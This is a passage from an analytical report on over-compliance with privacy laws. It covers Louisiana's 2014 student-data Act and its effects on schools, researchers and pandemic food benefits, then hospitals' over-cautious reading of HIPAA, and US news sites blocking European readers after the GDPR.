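Under the Act, employees could not "provide" identifying information to a person or entity. Hanging a drawing in a hallway where other families walk past it is a strained example of providing, so a school that took the drawings down for fear of the Act was probably over-complying. Football programmes and honour rolls fit the verb much better because they give the public a list of names, so a school that withheld them could fairly say that it was obeying an overbroad law. Yearbooks fall between these cases. The school could lawfully send names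 to a yearbook company under contract, but the Act may have barred it from giving the finished book to several hundred families.

FedScoop named no school that had cancelled a yearbook or taken down a drawing. A lawyer for Lifetouch, which photographed students at about 600 schools in the state, said she had not heard that the law was preventing its work. The company did have to negotiate more contracts case by case, as the Act's contracting provisions more or less required. FedScoop also reported that parents had to sign annual forms before schools could share data for photographs and reading software. The Act's annual form covered only college admission and financial aid, so a district that demanded a signature for a contracted photographer was asking for something the Act did not require.

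Schroder's amendment, Act 228, was meant to settle the matter and postponed the ban to 1 August 2015. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 228 (HB 718)* (2015) lists several smaller changes, such as letting schools use older records to correct reports to the state. The important change was to subsection H, which had protected staff, and others authorised by the superintendent, who needed records for their duties. Under the amendment, it protected these people if they followed a school board's policy.

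Schroder took this to mean that boards could set their own rules about rosters and honour rolls. But the clause was about access to records and only indirectly allowed a name to appear in a newspaper, and others concluded that nothing had changed or that the law had become stricter. LeJeune reported in *Students' 'right to privacy' laws continue to cause confusion* that, with 14 days left before the ban, groups were drawing opposite conclusions from the same sentence. The Acadia Parish school board postponed its decision. The Bogalusa Daily News reported that a national group had decided that schools could release no information, and that the Louisiana School Boards Association had passed this reading on to schools. Newspapers began calling the state press association to ask whether they could still get football rosters. The amendment had not changed the penalties, so anyone who chose the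 wrong reading still risked six months in jail.

The attorney general's opinion arrived on 29 July, three days before the ban, and approved a model policy from the same school boards association. LeJeune listed what the policy would allow unless a parent objected in writing: displays inside schools, sports, graduation programmes, yearbooks, transcripts for college applications and the directory information that federal law lets schools publish. Such opinions do not bind courts in Louisiana, but this one was the best protection a school board could get in the time left.

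The best evidence of over-compliance in this episode is that districts then reached different conclusions from the same statute and opinion.

St. Landry Parish's school board adopted a policy on 6 August that let schools keep releasing honour rolls and rosters unless parents signed a refusal. The superintendent expected few parents to sign, according to Eunice Today's *Public schools may release student information such as honor rolls, rosters*.

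A week later, Concordia Parish took the opposite approach. Schwarting (2015), in *Privacy policy affects student athletes*, reported that its schools would need a parent's written permission to read a football player's name over the loudspeaker or to publish the names of students who had earned honours. The superintendent, Paul Nelson, thought the law was aimed at the sharing of test data with the federal government and outside vendors, but that its wording applied to every district. On its attorneys' advice, the district had waited for the attorney general's opinion, and once that came, the district decided to cover every possibility.

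St. Mary Parish had adopted its policy in June and kept enforcing it after the opinion. A board member explained in The Daily Review's *New privacy policy raises concern at schools* that schools could not put a student's name or picture in programmes, yearbooks or newspapers without a signed form. At Morgan City High School, which had about 800 students and 50 clubs and teams, the principal offered incentives to classes that returned all their paperwork. Secretaries tracked the forms with stickers, and the school planned automated calls to families who had not replied.

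Concordia's loudspeaker rule meets all three tests for over-compliance. The attorney general had told boards they could permit such announcements, the district stopped making them without parents' permission, and it said the law was the reason. Its caution was understandable, because the attorney general's opinion was only advisory and the law carried a criminal penalty with no allowance for honest mistakes. The burden also seems to have been mostly paperwork. The coach at Ferriday High School said many forms had come back within days, and he expected the rest before the first game. The burden would have been greater for students whose parents never got around to signing, but no one appears to have counted them.

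### Researchers, and the case for a frightening law

The Act made little provision for outside researchers. By 2017 they could get identifiable records only with a data-sharing contract or a parent's written consent (Sparks, 2017, *Are Student-Privacy Laws Getting in the Way of Education Research?*). A University of Arkansas professor evaluating the state's school voucher programme had one week to analyse data at a secure site near New Orleans. To answer follow-up questions, he wrote code for data he could not see, with help from a Tulane University graduate student in Louisiana. He said researchers could still do solid work under the law, but that it took more time and money.

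This was partly what the law's supporters had wanted. Kim Nesmith, the education department's privacy director, said that parents feared both the department and researchers. Sparks reported that identifiable student data had to remain physically in Louisiana, but the amended section, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 17:3914* (2016), contains no such rule. It did stop the department's staff from sending even anonymised student information out of state, except for academic analysis of test results. The reported requirement may have come from contracts or departmental policy, in which case officials had added to what the statute required. Lawmakers passed a bill to give researchers more flexibility, but the governor vetoed it.

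Nesmith thought the law had a chilling effect on researchers and disliked how frightening it was, because fear made people "overreact". But Nesmith also valued the law's force, because nobody now had to be persuaded that student privacy mattered.

There were also concrete improvements. Before the Act, the state had used social security numbers to identify students in its records. Its contractor issued more than 700,000 replacement numbers in five months, and the department stopped collecting individual student records directly. Schools in St. Mary Parish, which had sometimes released student information without asking anyone, now had a procedure. Anderson credits the episode with clearer local policies and a closer look at which data the state needed. Anderson works for the Data Quality Campaign, a group that promotes the use of education data, so this praise from a critic deserves some weight.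 The group's interests may also affect how it describes the harm.

No source shows how many leaks or sales of student data the Act prevented, so its benefits are as hard to measure as its costs. The improvements may not have needed the harshest part of the law. The new identification numbers and contract terms came from specific duties that the Act placed on the department and school boards, and had little to do with punishing a secretary for an honest mistake.

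### The food benefits of 2020

The most serious documented failure came six years after the Act. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, Congress created the P-EBT programme, which gave grocery money to families whose children would normally have received free or cheap school meals. Louisiana's schools knew which children qualified, and its Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) issued the payment cards. DCFS explained in *Louisiana Reopens 2019-2020 P-EBT Applications for Families who did not apply* that the state's student privacy laws prevented it from paying families automatically, as other states did, so every family had to find out about the programme and apply.

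The first round eventually paid $137.1 million to 284,259 families, according to Louisiana DCFS's *Second Round of Pandemic EBT Benefits Coming to Eligible Louisiana Children*. That total includes no estimate of the eligible families who never applied. Kowalski (2020), another Data Quality Campaign employee, wrote in *Lesson from the state of Louisiana* that until that autumn every other state had issued the benefits automatically.

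The schools had read the Act correctly. It barred them from giving students' names to any "public or private entity", and its exceptions did not include a welfare agency. Lawmakers had meant to stop this general kind of sharing. Schroder had told the attorney general that one of the Act's main purposes was to keep the state from having broad access to identifiable student information, and DCFS was part of the state. But lawmakers had not imagined a case in which sharing would help feed children. The Act was still overbroad, since they had no good reason to block sharing for that purpose.

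Without the Act, the benefits would probably have been automatic, but perhaps not prompt. An anti-hunger advocate told WWNO, a New Orleans radio station, that assembling clean enough data was "a very substantial hurdle". The attorney general's generous reading of subsection H arguably allowed school boards to authorise DCFS staff under their own policies. But dozens of boards would have had to vote during an emergency, each relying on an advisory opinion that dealt with yearbooks and football teams.

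The Louisiana Legislature responded with a law, described in its *Résumé Digest Act 49 (HB 96)* (2020), that required every school in the meals programme, including private schools, to share student information with DCFS so that the agency could pay families automatically. Parents could decline. The governor signed the law in November 2020, more than six months after the schools had closed. Families did not have to apply for the second round of payments. Kowalski noted that the law was due to expire the following June.

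### From permission to duty

Later legislatures have reversed more of the choices made in 2014. A 2025 law ordered a yearly study of whether the job credentials that students earn in high school pay off, which requires the state to match students with their later wages. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 187 (HB 373)* (2025) records that the law removed social security numbers from the list of information that schools could not require. It also ended the need for permission to collect them from high school students working towards a diploma, and required schools to pass the numbers to the education department, which is roughly what parents had feared in 2014.

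In 2026 the legislature passed HB 632, which concerned LA FIRST, a state research system that links records on education, work and criminal justice. The House passed it 100 to 0 and the Senate 35 to 0, and the governor signed it on 2 June, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB632* (2026). The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 661* (2026), in force since 30 November, requires every public school authority to share student data with the system at least once a year. For high school students this includes names, birth dates and social security numbers, which the system must store separately from the rest of the data. Parents can opt out of this sharing when they register a child, and those who do not respond are now treated as having agreed.

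Some districts have kept the opposite rule for much less sensitive information, and require a parent's signature before sharing it. The East Baton Rouge Parish School System's *Parent Consent for Athletic Programs, Award Publicity, Honor Roll Lists* (2026), a form used in the district that includes the state capital, tells parents that they must sign for their child to appear in event programmes or be recognised for awards. In 2015, the attorney general had accepted a policy that required no signature for either. The form mentions a separate notice about directory information, so an unsigned form may not keep every name out of print. It also asks for consent to release transcripts for TOPS and limits that consent to one school year, although Act 228 had made such consent last until a parent withdrew it. The form was revised in July 2026 but is marked 2025–2026, a school year that had already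 ended.

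## Did HIPAA stop hospitals sharing health information, or did they stop themselves?

Louisiana's Act 837 banned almost all sharing of students' details, with a few exceptions. The HIPAA Privacy Rule is also a ban with exceptions, but its exceptions cover most of what a hospital ordinarily does with a medical record. A hospital that refuses to send a patient's records to her own doctor therefore usually cannot point to the text of the law, as a Louisiana school that refused to share a name often could.

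### What the rule requires, permits and forbids

Since April 2003, HIPAA's Privacy Rule has barred hospitals, doctors and insurers from using or disclosing identifiable health information unless the rule permits it or the patient authorises it in writing. They need the patient's signature, for example, before they give records to a life insurer, tell an employer the result of a pre-employment test or pass the patient's details to a drug company for its marketing.

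Hospitals do not need a patient's permission to share information for treatment, though HHS notes that they may choose to ask for consent first. Most other disclosures must be limited to the "minimum necessary" for their purpose. That limit does not apply to treatment, so a family doctor can send a specialist the entire chart.

A doctor may also talk to a patient's relatives and friends about anything relevant to their role in her care, if she agrees or has the chance to object and doesn't. Nobody has to sign anything. If she is unconscious, the doctor may talk to them if, in the doctor's professional judgement, it is in her best interests. A pharmacist may give her prescription to a neighbour collecting it for her.

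The rule also permits disclosure for twelve public purposes, including disease reporting, compliance with other laws, and research. Researchers can use records without patients' signatures if an institutional review board, a committee that vets research on people, grants a waiver. The board must find, among other things, that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the study could not practicably be done without the waiver.

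Charles and Lori Kels, a military lawyer and a psychiatrist, defend the discretion HIPAA gives clinicians in The Regulatory Review's *Preserving Clinician Discretion Under Health Privacy Regulation*. They acknowledge a common complaint that HIPAA concentrates on punishing improper sharing and hardly ever punishes insufficient sharing.

The Privacy Rule requires a hospital to discipline employees who break either the rule or the hospital's own privacy policies. This makes it riskier for staff to share records even when the rule permits it. If a hospital's policy requires a signature that the rule does not, a clerk who sends a record without one faces discipline despite obeying the rule.

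### The scan result

In Relias Media's *Privacy regs complicate patient communication*, William Spratt, a health-care lawyer in Miami, said his wife had a scan at a hospital's outpatient centre and later rang to ask it to send the results to her doctor. Staff told her to supply a written authorization or collect them herself. Spratt then explained to the staff that HIPAA lets a hospital share test results with the patient's doctor.

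He was right. In November 2003 HHS published an answer to this question, saying that providers may share health information for treatment, including X-rays and laboratory reports, without the patient's authorization.

So the rule did not forbid sending the results, and the centre held them back until Spratt stepped in. It is harder to tell whether the centre would have held them back without HIPAA. It may have asked for signatures for years before the rule. Some states also have stricter privacy laws, which HIPAA leaves in force, though Spratt mentioned none that applied. Relias Media reported that some hospitals, under pressure to produce compliance plans, had adopted blanket policies requiring authorization for every disclosure. Under such a policy, clerks don't have to distinguish a doctor from a life insurer, but patients may have to make an extra trip to sign.

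Kels and Kels note that an office may reasonably seek a patient's consent when a request is not urgent and staff do not recognise the person asking. That reason for asking for a signature hardly applied here, because the patient had made the request and staff could have confirmed her identity from details on file.

The article this story comes from also overstated the law. According to a passage about families, hospitals needed written authorization before disclosing information to a third party. Spratt gave the example of an 85-year-old woman who has a heart attack in Miami and whose son calls from New York. He said that without her prior authorization, the doctor could confirm that she was there and describe her basic condition, but could not go into detail about the heart attack. If the son helps with her care, the rule lets the doctor tell him much more. A hospital manager who read the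 article for advice on avoiding over-compliance would have learned a stricter rule than the real one.

Hospitals had also replaced patients' names on the boards behind nurses' stations with initials or other identifiers. Arnold Rosenbaum, a surgeon who ran a HIPAA consulting firm, said this made it difficult for doctors to find their patients and increased the risk of treating the wrong one. The rule allows for a visitor occasionally glimpsing a name if the hospital takes reasonable safeguards, so it did not require hospitals to remove the names altogether.

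These problems persisted even as hospitals got used to the rule. In *Denying Release of PHI can be a HIPAA Violation* (2016; PHI is protected health information), the lawyer Nicole DiMaria said that doctors' offices commonly refused to send records to another provider until the patient came in and signed a form. Another lawyer, Elizabeth Litten, said that on a busy day employees remember only that they were trained to protect information and what could happen if they didn't. Both advise health-care providers for a living and mostly see the cases that go wrong, so their accounts don't establish how often this happened. But HHS evidently saw a problem too, because that year it issued new fact sheets on sharing information without a patient's authorization, which Medical Economics called one of the most frequently misunderstood parts of the rule.

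### What researchers reported

Nobody seems to have counted the test results that hospitals wrongly refused to send. Medical researchers have documented their own difficulties with HIPAA in much more detail. In 2009, an Institute of Medicine committee gathered their evidence in the National Academies' *Effect of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*, including the largest survey, which the committee had commissioned.

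*Influence of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research* (Ness, 2007) reported the results of that survey of epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease and often need thousands of records. Thirteen professional societies distributed the web questionnaire. Of the 2,805 people who opened it, 1,527 had applied to a review board since the rule took effect and answered anonymously. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how much more difficult the rule had made research, 68% chose 4 or 5. Only about a quarter thought the rule had greatly improved confidentiality. According to MDedge's *HIPAA Privacy Rule May Impede Clinical Research*, one in nine had thought of a study but never submitted it because they expected their board to refuse it under HIPAA.

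A rule that often requires patients' written permission makes research harder even if everyone reads it correctly, so the 68% figure does not show over-compliance. The one-in-nine figure is closer to evidence of a chilling effect, because these researchers gave up before anyone had refused them, though some of them may have been right about what the rule allowed.

Ness also described five studies that boards should have approved without patients' signatures, either outright or with a waiver. Depending on the study, 5% to 34% of respondents expected their own board to reject it, and 13% to 27% did not know what the board would do. These were researchers' predictions, not boards' decisions, but they can be compared with the correct decision. Ness told the Pitt Chronicle's *Pitt Survey* that some boards had carried on as usual while others had essentially shut down many projects. Louisiana's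 parishes had differed in the same way in their responses to a single statute.

In 2004, the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality asked about the cause more directly. It interviewed 33 senior researchers, privacy and compliance officers and review-board directors in 18 states, and more than half blamed misreadings and overly conservative readings of the rule.

The committee warned readers not to rely too heavily on these surveys. People who have struggled with a rule are more likely to answer a survey about it, and they may have their own reasons for blaming it. Nobody can calculate a response rate for Ness's survey, because the societies emailed 10,347 addresses and many epidemiologists belong to more than one society. Two of the other surveys had response rates of about 40%. The Association of American Medical Colleges launched its survey on the day hospitals had to start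 complying, before anyone had time to adapt.

On the other hand, people in different professions made similar complaints in surveys from different years, and some of the people who applied the rule shared them. Among 11 review-board administrators at a network of research centres, almost all thought the rule had strengthened privacy, but most also said it had made research harder. Four of those boards demanded proof of privacy training from outside investigators, which the rule does not require.

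### When hospital policy changed and the law did not

The Privacy Rule left no unaffected state for comparison, so the best substitute is an institution that changed its policy while the rule stayed the same. The institution hosting Ness's study of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, did this more than once while she was recruiting pregnant women in Pittsburgh. The National Academies give her recruitment figures.

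| Period | What the institution allowed | Women recruited per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | Recruitment as usual, before the rule | 12.4 |
| Four months of 2002 | None, while it decided how to apply the rule | 0 |
| April–September 2003 | Recruitment, but no waivers | 2.5 |
| October 2003–May 2004 | Waivers, if the woman's doctor agreed first | 5.7 |
| June 2004 | No waivers, after a merger | 3.3 |

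Recruitment more than doubled when the institution began granting waivers and fell again when the waivers ended. The waivers recovered about a third of the weekly recruitment that the study had lost, and might have recovered more if doctors had not had to agree first. The complete halt came before hospitals had to comply with the rule. This was one study, and the last figure covers a single month, but the changes are hard to attribute to the text of the rule.

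Researchers could sometimes restore recruitment by reorganising their own work. In a study of how to inform veterans about a cancer-prevention trial, recruitment fell from 7 patients a week to 1.9 when the rule took effect and research assistants could no longer approach patients directly. The researchers then had the clinic's desk staff introduce the study and stationed a research assistant in view of patients. Recruitment rose to 7.1 a week and was 5.2 when they measured it again. The cost of recruiting each patient rose from $49 before the rule to $169, then fell to $65.

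Other losses came from the rule itself, because the institutions were doing what it required. A University of Michigan heart-disease registry used to ask patients by telephone for consent to a follow-up questionnaire, and 96% agreed. When HIPAA required written authorization, agreement fell to 34%. Those who signed were more likely to be older, married and white, and less likely to die within six months, so a study based on them alone would have made the disease look less deadly. The switch from telephone to paper probably accounts for part of the fall. A Mayo Clinic experiment isolated the effect of the form by randomly assigning 6,939 people to receive it or not. Fewer than 40% of those who received the form took part, compared with 55% of those who didn't.

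But hospitals decided how hard the form was to read. The Mayo researchers used a single page and found no sign that the people who signed differed from those who didn't. Most institutions used something longer. Another team examined templates from 125 leading academic medical centres and 31 independent review boards, and found that the authorization added an average of 744 words to the consent form and typically required a college reading level. They suspected that many institutions saw the form as protection against liability. The rule requires authorizations to be in plain language, so lawyers who added clauses to protect the hospital may have made the form less compliant.

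### Fear and the enforcement record

Some hospitals said they feared the penalties. Researchers at the University of Washington asked 19 hospitals for medical records to check the accuracy of birth records. The Privacy Rule allowed the hospitals to rely on the university's review, but none did. Ten did a quick review of their own. The other nine insisted on a full one and gave the rule's civil and criminal penalties as their main reason.

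In a survey of 396 health-services researchers, 16% said fear of penalties had kept institutions from giving researchers data, while 24% said institutions had considered the penalties and shared the data anyway. The Association of Academic Health Centers' *HIPAA Creating Barriers to Research and Discovery* describes focus groups in which participants said fear of punishment was driving decisions about clinical research. The association, which represents institutions that wanted the rule changed, chose which remarks to print.

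Caution about HIPAA sometimes led hospitals to neglect another law. After HIPAA's Privacy Rule took effect, 17 hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area restricted the state cancer registry's access to patient data. State law required hospitals to report cancer cases to the registry, and the Privacy Rule permits any disclosure that another law requires. The resulting dispute lasted two years and nearly ended a study of why African Americans in the area had a higher risk of lung cancer.

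This fear looks excessive compared with the penalties. Until Congress raised the limits in 2009, HHS could fine a hospital no more than $100 for a violation, or $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement. HHS seeks voluntary compliance before it penalises anyone, and it does not fine a hospital that corrects a violation within 30 days unless wilful neglect caused it. Criminal penalties apply only to people who knowingly obtain or disclose information. Louisiana's Act 837 gave a school secretary none of these protections.

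HHS imposed its first civil money penalty under the rule in 2011, almost eight years after hospitals had to comply, and it was for withholding information. According to HHS's *Civil Money Penalty*, Cignet Health, a Maryland provider, had denied 41 patients access to their own records. HHS fined Cignet $1.3 million for those refusals and $3 million for failing to cooperate with the investigation. Cignet had ignored a subpoena and handed over the records only after HHS won a court judgment.

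This does not mean that careless sharing was safe. The pharmacy chain CVS had already paid $2.25 million in 2009 to settle a case about prescription labels that its shops had thrown into bins the public could reach. HHS was not the only threat, either, since lawsuits over research had begun to name individual members of review boards as defendants. And most of the surveys date from 2003 to 2008, so respondents could not have taken any lesson from Cignet. (HHS has since brought many more cases over patients' access to their records.)

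As in the earlier worked example, weak enforcement can still make institutions very cautious when they lose little by being cautious. A hospital that declines to send a scan result loses almost nothing, and its clerk avoids the risk of being disciplined for breaching the privacy policy, so even a remote chance of trouble for sharing the result may be enough to make them refuse.

### HIPAA as an excuse

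Hospital staff sometimes cite HIPAA for reasons that have little to do with fear of violating it. In 2014 a mother at a Missouri hospital photographed her son during an audiology appointment, and the audiologist objected and called security. A guard told her she was violating HIPAA, demanded her phone so that the picture could be deleted, and escorted her out when she refused. HIPAA did not prohibit her from taking the picture. The audiologist may simply not have wanted to be in it, a reasonable wish. If so, better training might have stopped the guard from citing HIPAA, but the audiologist would still have objected.

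Hospitals may also have withheld information for administrative convenience. If their only reason was fear of breaking HIPAA, they should be most helpful when patients ask for their own records, which HIPAA requires them to release. To check how hospitals handled such requests, Lye, Forman and colleagues telephoned the records departments of 83 top-ranked hospitals in 2017, posing as patients and following a script. They compared the answers with the hospitals' own request forms in *Assessment of US Hospital Compliance With Regulations for Patients’ Requests* (2018).

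All 83 hospitals said on the phone they could release a patient's entire record, but only 44 offered that option on their forms. Thirty-nine said they could email records, though the rule entitles patients to the format they ask for if the hospital can readily produce it. Of the 82 that quoted a price for a 200-page record, 48 quoted more than the $6.50 the government recommended for records kept electronically, and one quoted $541.50. Six gave processing times longer than their state allowed.

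High fees and missing tick-boxes don't protect anyone's privacy, so excessive caution about disclosure can't explain them. Revenue might explain the fees, but the inconsistencies look more like neglect. Among the 29 hospitals that published a price, only nine quoted the same one over the phone, and 17 quoted a lower price or none at all. A hospital that used fees to make money or discourage requests would be unlikely to quote less over the phone than on its form. The comparison with $6.50 is a little unfair, because callers asked about records sent by post, and paper copies cost more to produce.

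Hospitals might also keep records from rivals for commercial reasons, since patients are less likely to leave if their records are hard to move. Congress was concerned enough about this to ban "information blocking" in 2016. Lye and colleagues could not test this motive directly, because their callers asked for their own records. However, the 63 hospitals that would not fax records to patients said they would fax them to doctors. This is evidence against both a general reluctance to release records and the kind of refusal Spratt's wife met, at least among leading hospitals in 2017.

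Staff also disclose more than the rule allows, as CVS did when it threw labels in the bin, so fear probably doesn't govern everything they do with patients' information. Ignorance of the rule would lead them to share too much as well as too little. But releasing a record to a doctor's office requires an employee to approve the request and perhaps take the blame later, while nobody makes a comparable decision before throwing a label away. Training that only tells staff to be careful could therefore lead them to refuse more requests for records without keeping any labels out of the bin.

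## Why did some services leave Europe when the GDPR took effect?

An American newspaper that disliked the GDPR could stop serving Europeans, whereas American hospitals had to comply with HIPAA because they could not stop treating Americans. The newspaper's website could recognise European visitors by their internet addresses and show them a short notice instead of the news. South reported in *More than 1,000 U.S. news sites are still unavailable in Europe* (2018) that about a third of the 100 largest US newspapers were doing this by August 2018, less than three months after the law took effect.

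### What the publishers faced

A newspaper in Nebraska may sell nothing to readers in Portugal, but its website probably tracks them. Many news sites carry advertising that depends on cookies, small files that let advertising companies recognise the same browser on different sites. Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues explain in *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?* (2022) that this tracking was enough to bring a site's dealings with European visitors under the GDPR.

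The publisher therefore needed a legal ground for tracking its European readers. It could ask for their consent, or it could claim that it needed the data for its "legitimate interests". The second ground was attractive because readers did not have to click anything, but in May 2018 nobody could be sure that it covered advertising. In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator published its opinion that it did not. In 2021, IAB Europe, which represents the online advertising industry, advised its members that they could not use legitimate interests to justify tracking cookies.

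The GDPR's maximum fine was €20 million or a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, so a small newspaper could face a fine larger than its yearly revenue. Earlier European law already had some of the GDPR's requirements, including the need for consent or a legitimate interest, but its penalties were much weaker.

The EU passed the law in April 2016, which gave companies two years to prepare, but few seem to have used the time well. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked Google searches for "GDPR", posts on app developers' forums and edits to the Wikipedia article, and found that all three peaked in the quarter when the law took effect. Starting earlier would have helped a publisher list its cookies and hire a lawyer, but the publisher still would not have known which consent software regulators would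 accept.

### Who left

Some publishers planned in advance to block European readers. Digiday's *The extremist approach to GDPR* reported that Well+Good, a health and lifestyle site, meant to do so while it worked out how to comply. Fortune (2018) found that Instapaper, which saves articles to read later, was "temporarily unavailable" in Europe on the day the GDPR took effect. A&E Television Networks had blocked the sites of its History and Lifetime channels but left its youth channel, Viceland, open. Instapaper came back about two months later.

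The blocking was rare across the web and concentrated in local news. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (Afroz, Javed and colleagues, 2018) compared whether 7,081 popular websites loaded in London, Frankfurt and Sofia before and after the law took effect. Seventy-four had stopped working in all three cities. Forty-seven of these, all local news sites, showed a notice that blamed the GDPR or unspecified legal reasons. One was The Advocate, the main newspaper in Louisiana's capital. Most of the other 27 sites gave no explanation, so some may have failed for unrelated reasons.

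The larger counts come from Joseph O'Connor, a self-described "rogue archivist". He began counting after the shooting at the Capital Gazette in Annapolis, Maryland, when he could not read the local coverage from Europe. By August 2018 he had listed 1,071 US news sites that were unavailable in the EU, according to TechRadar's *Over 1,000 US news sites still unavailable in EU following GDPR*.

Far fewer than 1,000 separate decisions led to the blocking of those sites. Thurman, Sly and colleagues (2022) note in *Forbidden fruit or soured grapes?* that every newspaper site owned by Tribune Publishing, New Media Investment Group or Lee Enterprises blocked Europeans, while those owned by Gannett, McClatchy, Advance Publications and Digital First Media did not. Jason Kint, a representative of digital publishers, told Canadian MPs in testimony published by openparliament.ca that fewer sites had left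 than the press suggested, and that Google and other critics of the law liked to exaggerate the number. He described Tribune's exit as a trade-off between risk and "Is it worth it?"

The New York Times and the Washington Post never blocked Europeans. The Post kept its site open by giving up much of its advertising technology in Europe. It stopped selling personalised advertisements to European visitors through Google's exchange and switched off the system that managed data about them. Its head of automated advertising said, "We got rid of basically everything," in Digiday's *The Washington Post scrapped many programmatic tools to comply with GDPR*.

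### Fear or arithmetic?

A publisher that understood the law perfectly could still have decided to leave. Suppose that European visitors bring it a yearly profit *R*, that complying costs *C* a year, and that even after complying it has a chance *p* each year of a fine *F* for some mistake. Complying is better than leaving only if

*R* > *C* + *pF*

The figures below are invented, with one dollar equal to one euro. The fine in each case is the maximum, $20 million.

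| Publisher | Profit from Europeans (*R*) | Cost of complying (*C*) | Chance of the fine (*p*) above which leaving pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper chain | $50,000 | $80,000 | Leaves even at zero |
| Specialist magazine | $150,000 | $80,000 | 0.35% |
| National newspaper | $12 million | $1 million | 55% |

The local chain would leave even if it did not fear a fine, because it would lose $30,000 a year by complying. The national newspaper would stay unless it expected regulators to treat it very badly. Only the magazine's decision depends on how it judges the risk. It should stay if the law is clear, but a one-in-200 chance of the maximum fine would cost it $100,000 a year on average, more than the $70,000 it earns by complying. If it expected a fine of $400,000 instead, it would stay as long as the chance was below 17.5%.

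The magazine could also take a middle course, like the Post's. If it stopped tracking Europeans, kept 60% of its profit from them and spent only $40,000 a year on compliance, it would earn $50,000 and leave little for a regulator to punish. So fear alone is a poor reason for the magazine to block its European readers. The same course would bring the local chain $30,000 but cost it $40,000, a loss of $10,000.

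This arithmetic explains why a small publisher wouldn't comply, but not why it would block European readers rather than ignore the law. By ignoring the law, the local chain would keep its $50,000 from Europe. That would be worth more than leaving as long as the chain thought the yearly chance of a $20 million fine was below 0.25%. Many small publishers probably did ignore the law. Poynter (2021) described European readers guessing whether an American news site would be too small to have heard of the GDPR, large enough to block them or rich enough to comply. One publisher's employee told Poynter that his company complied but doubted that it had to, since it had no European subsidiary to penalise.

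A publisher that blocked Europeans therefore either thought the risk of a fine was real or did not want to break the law. The EU meant to stop publishers from tracking readers without a legal ground, so to that extent the law worked as intended. But the law allowed publishers to let Europeans read the news, so blocking them was also over-compliance. The local chain needed a cheaper way to comply, and a clearer explanation of the law would not have helped it.

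Publishers' explanations pointed to both the small size of the European market and uncertainty about the rules. Lee Enterprises had no plans to comply and called its European traffic "de minimis", according to Reints (2018). The publisher of the entertainment site Topix thought Europe was too small a market to justify taking unknown risks. A New York trade association for digital publishers put more weight on uncertainty, because its members did not know which tools for collecting consent would satisfy regulators.

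The split between newspaper chains is harder to explain by costs alone. Gannett and Lee both owned many local papers with few European readers, but Lee blocked European visitors and Gannett didn't. Gannett also owned USA Today, which had a national and foreign audience, so perhaps it could spread the cost of compliance across its papers. But Tribune owned large papers too, and it blocked European visitors. Thurman and colleagues conclude that size mattered much less than institutional and management factors, so the decision seems to have depended a good deal on who was in charge, as with Louisiana's school boards.

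### What happened when they came back

Several well-known publications later readmitted Europeans, and Thurman and colleagues studied whether the readers came back. They looked at the Los Angeles Times, the Chicago Tribune and Us Weekly, which had shut Europeans out, and USA Today, which had given them a site with less content and almost no tracking. The data covered July 2017 to July 2021 and came from Comscore, a company that records the browsing of volunteer panels. Only British visitors were numerous enough to study, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of Europe.

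A fall in British visitors might have had other causes, such as a new paywall or weaker reporting. The researchers therefore divided each site's number of British visitors by its number of Canadian visitors, who had kept full access. They did the same for six American sites that had never restricted Europeans, to see whether British interest in American news was falling anyway.

| Site | Restriction | Fall in visitors during it | Fall after it ended | Share of the later fall that the wider market could explain |
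|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Blocked for 7 months | 82% | 55% | 20–53% |
| Chicago Tribune | Blocked for 22–23 months | 89% | 61% | 28–75% |
| USA Today | Reduced site for 28 months | 59% | 57% | 21–80% |
| Us Weekly | Blocked for almost 19 months | 96% | 44% | A quarter to all of it |

Both falls are measured against the months before the restriction. The falls during a full block don't reach 100% because Comscore counted people who saw the notice.

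The ranges in the last column are wide because the British-to-Canadian ratio fell by very different amounts at the comparison sites. Over the period used for the Chicago Tribune, it fell by 17% at the New York Post and by 46% at the New York Times. The market explains about a quarter of the Tribune's loss if the Post was typical, and three quarters if the Times was. Over the period used for Us Weekly, the ratio fell by 11% at People and by 64% at TMZ. TMZ's drop was bigger than Us Weekly's own, so Us Weekly's block may have done no lasting damage.

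However, some of the three newspapers' loss remains whichever rival they are compared with. Their readers did not obviously move to the American papers that had stayed open, since those papers' British audiences also shrank during the blocks. But USA Today's remaining readers visited more often and read more once they had the full site again.

If a publisher leaves only until the law becomes clearer, a lasting loss can make its exit permanent, even after every legal doubt has gone. If the magazine in the example returned to find its European profit halved to $75,000, that profit would no longer cover the $80,000 cost of complying. The study can't show how often this happened, because it included only large titles that came back. Comscore had too few British panellists to measure a smaller paper such as the Tuscaloosa News in Alabama.

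Nobody appears to have published a recent count of the news sites that still block Europeans. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Over 40 per cent of US news sites are still blocked* (May 2019) reported that 42% of the American news sites tested were closed to Europeans and another 9% offered a limited service. The figures came from Top10VPN, a site that reviews software people can use to get around such blocks. Poynter reported that by October 2021, nine of the ten largest American newspapers complied with the GDPR and only Newsday still blocked Europeans.

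A later survey of websites in general suggests that few block Europeans. In December 2024, Grossman, Smith and colleagues could reach 1,335 non-European sites from a New York address and 1,308 from a Paris one (*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, 2025). The difference is 2%, and some of it may have nothing to do with the GDPR. Their sample was not chosen to represent news, so the share of small American newspapers that block Europeans could be much higher.

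### Did Europeans get less news and fewer apps?

Before the GDPR, the advertising industry warned that strict privacy law would leave Europeans with less free content. Lefrere and colleagues tested this on 909 news and media sites in the United States and six European countries. They visited each site repeatedly from European and American addresses and recorded its cookies and consent notices. They also counted its new pages and measured its traffic and Facebook reactions to its articles. The data began as early as April 2017 and ended in November 2019.

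The study found no statistically significant effect of the GDPR on how much new content European sites published compared with American ones, or on how readers engaged with it on social media. Near the end of the period, visitors to European sites viewed slightly fewer pages each. Few sites closed, and European sites were no more likely to close than American ones.

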